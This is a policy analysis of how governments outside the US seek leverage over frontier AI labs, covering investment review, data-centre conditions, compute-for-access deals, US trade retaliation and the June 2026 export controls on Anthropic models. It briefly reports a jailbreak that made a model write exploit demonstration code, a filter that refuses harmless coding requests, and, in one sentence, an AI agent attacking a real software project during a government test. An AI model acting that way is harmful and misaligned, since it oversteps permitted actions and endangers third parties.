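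This is one of the clearest cases of an outside government making a frontier developer give up something valuable. But China acted to keep technology and talent out of American hands, not to improve safety, and Meta didn't have to change how it tests or releases any model. China's success also depended heavily on the founders being in Beijing. Other Chinese founders may now leave earlier and stay away, which would make the method less effective each time it is used.

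Many democracies can review the sale of a company, though they can't normally stop researchers from leaving. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block a purchase, undo it or attach conditions. The Act covers only deals since November 2020, so it doesn't apply to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. It could apply if an American lab tried to buy Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up worth $5.1 billion and founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. Ministers could require the buyer to let the AI Security Institute test models built with the start-up's technology before release. They would have to justify this on national security grounds, which should be possible if the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

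### The data centres labs use abroad

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But American labs are also planning some very large sites abroad. The companies announced the sizes below in 2025, and some plans may have changed since.

| Site | Lab and partners | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, with G42 and Oracle | 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
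| Saudi Arabia | xAI, with Humain | 500 megawatts |
| Narvik, Norway | OpenAI, with Nscale and Aker | 230 megawatts at first |
| North-east England | OpenAI, with Nscale and Nvidia | 8,000 chips, possibly rising to 31,000 |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Google, with Adani and Airtel | About $15 billion over five years |

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Labs want many of these sites to serve customers, but some could also train frontier models. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 31,000 chips would reach California's threshold in about 37 days, and 8,000 would take nearly five months.

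A government could attach these conditions to planning permission, a subsidy or a grid connection:

- Security. The operator guards the weights to an agreed standard and lets officials inspect the site. Iran has threatened the planned site in Abu Dhabi, so the danger isn't only from thieves.
- Reporting. The operator tells the government when one customer uses more than, say, 5,000 chips for over a month.
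- Access for testers. The lab lets a government team test its models on local machines before release.
- A share of the computing. The operator reserves perhaps 5% for universities, hospitals or safety researchers.

Reporting requirements are the easiest to check, since data centre operators already measure each customer's usage for billing. But a lab can avoid them by training its models in Texas and using the foreign data centre only to serve customers. Security requirements help only if the local copy of a model would otherwise be the easiest to steal.

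### What governments have asked for so far

Some published agreements with labs mention safety. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with Britain in July 2025 covers both infrastructure investment and research with the AI Security Institute. Anthropic also mentions the institute's tests in its announcement of a partnership to build AI tools for British public services. But OpenAI's memorandum isn't binding, and it doesn't make the investment conditional on the research. When OpenAI paused its British data centre project in April 2026, the institute carried on testing its models, including GPT-5.5 that month, so the data centre can't have given Britain much influence over the tests.

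In September 2025, Britain agreed with the United States to work on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", as Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* reports. An American lab could cite this agreement against safety conditions, although it doesn't prohibit them.

In the Gulf, the security conditions mostly protect the United States. The White House said in May 2025 that the United Arab Emirates had agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and to stop chips from reaching other countries. Washington can insist on this because it licenses the chip exports. The full terms aren't public, so they may also cover model safety.

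The Emirati agreement resembles what analysts call a compute-for-access deal. In such a deal, a country provides computing power, or the land, electricity and money to build it, and receives guaranteed use of advanced chips or models in return. Press reports in 2025 described preliminary terms under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company, and the rest to American companies building there. Another country might ask for a lab's newest model on the day Americans get it, and enough local machines to keep hospitals and ministries running if foreign services fail.

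Leicht recommends that middle powers bargain early for access to computing power and models, because their terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists four strategies, including aligning with one of the two AI superpowers and spreading risk across several countries' AI.

These deals have two weaknesses for a government that cares about safety. A lab can't keep a promise of access if the US government forbids it, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. And a country that bargains for earlier access to a model will find it awkward to ask the lab, in the same negotiation, to delay that model for testing. Asking for both makes sense only if the tests can happen before the American release, because then they don't delay the country's own access.

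### Whether the lab holds the stronger hand

Countries compete for investment from AI labs, and many officials would say that setting any conditions will drive a lab to build somewhere else. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, British officials drew up proposals to attract the company, including a larger London office and a second stock market listing there, according to AI News.

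OpenAI announced its British data centre project, Stargate UK, during Trump's state visit in September 2025, but *Introducing Stargate UK* committed the company only to "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026. On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused the project until "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026)). The British government could only express disappointment.

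The pause supports the officials' view that labs can walk away, but it gives little reason to think that safety conditions would drive them out. OpenAI didn't say which regulation it meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) points to Britain's unsettled rules on training with copyrighted material, and also suggests OpenAI was controlling its spending before a stock market listing. Energy is the more concrete problem, as The Next Web puts British industrial electricity prices at more than four times American ones. If power costs 24p per kilowatt-hour in Britain and 6p in Texas, electricity for a 100-megawatt site running all year would cost about £158 million more in Britain. Letting a government team test a model might cost $30 million, on the assumption used earlier for Anthropic, and reporting large training runs would cost far less. A lab that can accept British electricity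 prices is therefore unlikely to leave because of testing or reporting requirements.

Electricity was also the problem at Loughton in Essex, where Nscale is planning a £2 billion data centre. Microsoft pulled out in October 2026 after the date for grid power slipped to the 2030s, but Nscale said it remained committed (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). The site's developer is therefore more exposed to local pressure than the customer who rents it, and a condition that binds only Nscale may never affect a lab.

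A government's bargaining position should improve once a site is running. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company can demand good terms before it builds a mine, but it can't move the mine afterwards. The theory only partly fits data centres, because a lab with spare capacity elsewhere can move its work much faster than a mining company can open a new mine. But labs have been short of computing capacity. Changing the terms after construction will also deter future investors, so a government should write its conditions into the first agreement.

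Grid connections may be the best thing a government can bargain with. In Britain a developer can build a data centre in about two years but may wait three to eight for power, and the queue for connections roughly tripled between November 2024 and June 2025. An earlier place in that queue could be worth more to a lab than a subsidy. Ministers could offer one to sites whose main customer is a lab that agrees to report large training runs and to let the AI Security Institute test its models before release. If the lab broke the agreement before the power was connected, ministers could move the site back down the queue.

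## Preparing for the host government's response

A lab that dislikes a foreign government's demand can ask its own government for help. The United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI safety, but it controls tariffs, visas and export licences, and since 2025 it has used or threatened all of them in disputes over other countries' technology rules. In June 2026 it also cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. The cutoff wasn't retaliation for a foreign AI law, but other governments learned from it how much they could lose if the United States did retaliate.

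### What the United States can do to a government that acts

Washington's usual threat is a tariff under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, explain that the president can tax imports from a country if his administration finds that country's trade practices "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". The US trade representative investigates, consults the other government and generally decides within a year. 冯 (2026), in the Yicai article *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, points out that the law covers burdens on American services and investment as well as goods. It could therefore apply to a rule about AI models.

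Such a tariff mostly hurts exporters who have nothing to do with AI. Trade ministers will compare its cost with the fine that prompted it, even if the AI Office doesn't. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year. If trade didn't shrink, an extra 5% tariff would cost up to €25 billion a year, more than ten times the $2 billion maximum fine in the earlier Anthropic example.

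The United States gives up almost nothing by imposing visa bans. In July 2025 it revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had blocked X, citing censorship and his role in prosecuting a former president. That December it barred five Europeans, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Thierry Breton, who had overseen the EU's digital laws as a commissioner. A ban doesn't change any law, but it may make officials with family or career plans in the United States more cautious.

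The US can also suspend a technology deal. According to press reports in December 2025, it had stopped work on the technology partnership it signed with Britain three months earlier, because of disputes over Britain's digital services tax, food standards and other trade issues. The partnership wasn't legally binding, so Britain had no legal remedy.

Chip restrictions are a more serious threat to a country that is building data centres. In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes or platform rules he considered unfair. The chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. The stated reason for the licences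 is that chips might be diverted, and no public evidence connects the licences to Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok in January 2026.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, was available only to organisations in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to restrict access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

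The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its comparison is specific enough for other testers to check.

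Accounts of the cause differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

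The department had used an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

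Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person in the world. The department had also long held that using software over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the underlying technology. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power.

The government's best counterargument may rest on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's replies. If foreign labs can copy a model's abilities that way, giving them access might amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this, because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer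 with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. A foreign government would be unwise to count on an American court to restore its access, since even a successful case could take far longer than the three weeks this order lasted.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The letter also let the company's foreign employees use the model again. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

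The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

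Anthropic's commitments were more detailed. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter refuses harmless coding requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary users.

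### How other governments and customers reacted

The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It then negotiated with the White House to try to restore access (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* said it had "zero chance" of getting one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that didn't protect British users from the ban.

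Customers had no warning. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). French politicians called for more support for Mistral, and liberals in the European Parliament wanted faster investment in computing and research. At the G7 summit in France that week, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Such a scheme would help the countries it admitted but leave other countries more exposed.

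### Who had leverage over whom

The US government took eighteen days to get Anthropic to add a safeguard to a released model and promise more testing before release. No outside government is publicly known to have got as much from a frontier lab so quickly. Part of this was not entirely new, because Anthropic had been sharing models with American testers for nearly two years. The letter also affected other labs. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

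Foreign governments seem to have had very little leverage over the US government, which restored access for American organisations first and dropped the general controls only after Anthropic had made its commitments. Protests from abroad may have helped, but American customers were also losing access, and their complaints could explain the decision equally well. Foreign governments also temporarily lost the ability to threaten a ban, because their citizens could no longer use the model anyway.

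Using this power also hurts the United States. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries that aim to build national AI capacity, and argues that the order encourages more. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to distrust American suppliers and look for others. Some of that distrust remains. Interruptions also push customers towards Chinese models, according to War on the Rocks. But these losses build up over years, while a hospital that loses access to a model notices the same day, so Washington can often outlast a foreign government in a short dispute.

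An outside government can also lose access to a model without an order from the host government. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials suspected that the company was aligning itself with the Trump administration. Anthropic hasn't explained the decision, which could also plausibly be because a Mythos 5 agent attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time and later included Mythos 5.1 in its October study, so this was a delay for one model. A government that relies on a voluntary agreement to test models would struggle to tell whether such a delay was political.

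### American pressure on digital and AI rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on its technology companies. Ten days later, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. The table covers the main disputes with four governments since then.

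| Government | What the US wanted | What it did or threatened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | An end to its digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| Britain | Concessions on its digital services tax, food standards and other trade issues | Suspended the technology partnership in December 2025 | Britain announced wider rules for chatbots in February 2026 |
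| South Korea | Fair treatment of American firms under platform rules and network fees | Included the demand in the November 2025 trade deal | South Korea agreed, and its AI Basic Act took effect on schedule |
| EU | Weaker digital laws and no Code of Practice in its draft form | Letter in April 2025, linked steel tariffs to digital rules that November, announced a trade investigation in July 2026 | The EU kept its laws, published the Code and began enforcing it |

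Canada gave in fastest because it had the most to lose: about three quarters of its goods exports went to the United States. A tax is also easy to abandon, and the first payments on this one were due the next day. The concession restarted the talks but gave Canada little protection. The US raised tariffs on many Canadian goods that August, and in October Trump broke off talks again over a television advertisement.

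The British case is more mixed. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* describes how, two months after the US suspended the partnership, the prime minister promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. But in 2024 Britain had also promised a law on the most powerful AI models, and press reports in February 2025 said ministers had postponed it partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Britain still had no such law by July 2026. Pressure may therefore work best before a bill exists, because a minister can then delay it without admitting a retreat.

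A trade threat that closely follows an AI law is not necessarily a response to it. On 26 January 2026, four days after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15% to 25%. His stated complaint was that the country's parliament had been slow to approve its trade deal with the United States. Before the threat, the government had already promised not to impose fines under the act for at least a year, a delay that Korean start-ups had also wanted.

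The dispute with the EU escalated in the summer of 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On 21 July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the EU's laws on digital markets and online services. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the digital markets law, and on 24 July Trump announced the investigation. He predicted that the EU would have to reverse its fines entirely.

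The AI Office gained its power to fine frontier labs nine days after that announcement and sent its first formal questions a month after it, so the threat didn't stop enforcement from starting. But answering questions is a very small burden for a lab, which gave American officials little to object to. The first large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test of whether the threat can deter enforcement.

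Most of these demands concerned taxes, app stores and online speech. The clearest attack on frontier safety rules was the April 2025 letter in which the US mission to the EU opposed the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code three months later, and most of the large American labs signed it. A foreign government shouldn't assume that Washington will fight a testing requirement as hard as it fights a tax, particularly if the labs have accepted the requirement.

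### Whether pressure weakened the AI Act

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act are the best place to look for the effects of American pressure, because they delayed a large part of the law. The deadline for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, moved back sixteen months to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, moved back a year to August 2028. The amendments also shifted AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into separate machine safety law, and gave companies a few more months to make AI-generated content detectable.

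The amendments left the frontier rules almost untouched. The computing threshold, testing and reporting duties, and maximum fine stayed the same, and enforcement began on the planned date. They even added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which gained support after the Grok scandal.

Pressure from European industry explains most of this. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. German manufacturers wanted the change for machinery. On 18 November 2025 the French and German leaders backed a delay of the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed it the next day. The executives got most of what they wanted for high-risk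 systems but no pause for general-purpose models.

American pressure explains these results less well. If it had caused the changes, the EU would probably have cut the frontier duties first, because American labs bear most of their cost and the US mission had attacked the Code directly. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered lower steel tariffs in return for changes to the EU's digital rules, but he made the offer in Brussels five days after the Commission proposed the delay.

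The US government may still have had some influence. American companies sell a lot of high-risk software, so they also benefit from the delay, and European leaders who feared a trade war had another reason to listen to their own industry. US pressure could also make the Commission slower to open cases or quicker to settle them, without the public being able to tell. But the public evidence suggests that an official who wants to protect a frontier safety rule in Europe should worry at least as much about domestic companies as about the US government.

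### Defences and what they cost

If several countries adopt the same rule, a lab loses more by leaving their markets, and the US has to retaliate against all of them to protect it. Six markets that each supply 4% of a lab's revenue would together be worth more to it than the EU was in the Anthropic example. But a large group isn't guaranteed to escape retaliation, since Trump announced new tariffs on more than 60 countries on a single day in July. Joint action is also slow, because the most reluctant member can delay or weaken the rule. Since 2023, the EU has had an anti-coercion law that lets it answer economic threats with tariffs or limits on foreign services, but using it requires the support of a large majority of member states, and the EU had never done so by early 2026.

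Nolan reports that after the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A cheaper first step would be to agree on one incident report form and one set of tests, which would also lower the labs' costs and give the US government less reason to object.

The US can more easily call a law discriminatory if it affects only a handful of American companies than if it is a privacy, consumer or product liability law that has applied to local firms for years. Regulators can also use existing laws without new legislation, as Italy and South Korea both did to get changes to chatbots. But as those cases showed, such laws rarely cover a lab's testing or internal deployment.

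A ministry that depends on one model can keep a contract for another and route some of its work there every day to make sure the replacement works. Suppose a health service spends £20 million a year on AI and adapting its systems to a second model costs £2 million. It would be paying a 10% premium to be able to switch within days. But the second supplier needs to be outside the United States. On 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both limiting access to their newest models because of the US government, so a customer using both companies would have lost both.

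**Open-weight models.** If a country runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no foreign government can switch it off remotely. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the leading American ones. They are good enough for most office work, but perhaps not for defending a power grid against attackers with better models. Most of them are also Chinese. Open weights pose a further problem for a government that wants safer AI, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy.

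**A home-built frontier model** is the most expensive defence. Leicht estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years. The EU's technology sovereignty package of June 2026 aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) over ten years, and that has to cover chips, data centres, cloud services and software as well as AI. Nolan notes that the Commission hasn't confirmed where the money will come from. The project would also rely on American chips, so for its first few years it would make its members more dependent on the US government's goodwill.

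Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead. This would cost far less and keep basic services running during a cutoff, but it wouldn't give Europe more influence over how American labs develop their most capable systems.

### Whether independence weakens safety demands

Some people who want stricter rules worry that the pursuit of independence will weaken those rules. A government that funds a national AI company wants it to succeed, and the company soon tells the government that safety duties are holding it back. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. Mistral, then less than a year old, had lobbied against such rules. The reaction to the June order also supports this worry. Tom Tugendhat,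 a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argues that talk of "existential risk" serves to justify locking down the most advanced models.

But dependence weakens safety demands too. A country that could lose its best model overnight will hesitate to fine the company that supplies it, and will ask Washington for access before it asks for anything else. Europe did roughly this in the second half of June. Having a national champion also doesn't prevent a government from regulating it. France, Germany and Italy lost the argument in 2023, and Mistral has since signed the Code of Practice.

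Both sides are partly right, because they have different kinds of independence in mind. A second supplier or a downloaded model protects hospitals and ministries without giving the government a stake in the frontier race, and it makes a threat to ban a careless lab more believable. Building a national frontier lab would give the government that stake, along with the conflict between safety and competitiveness that the United States faces now. If the government builds one anyway, it should require independent testing and incident reporting in the funding agreement from the start, when the company needs the money and has no customers to lose.
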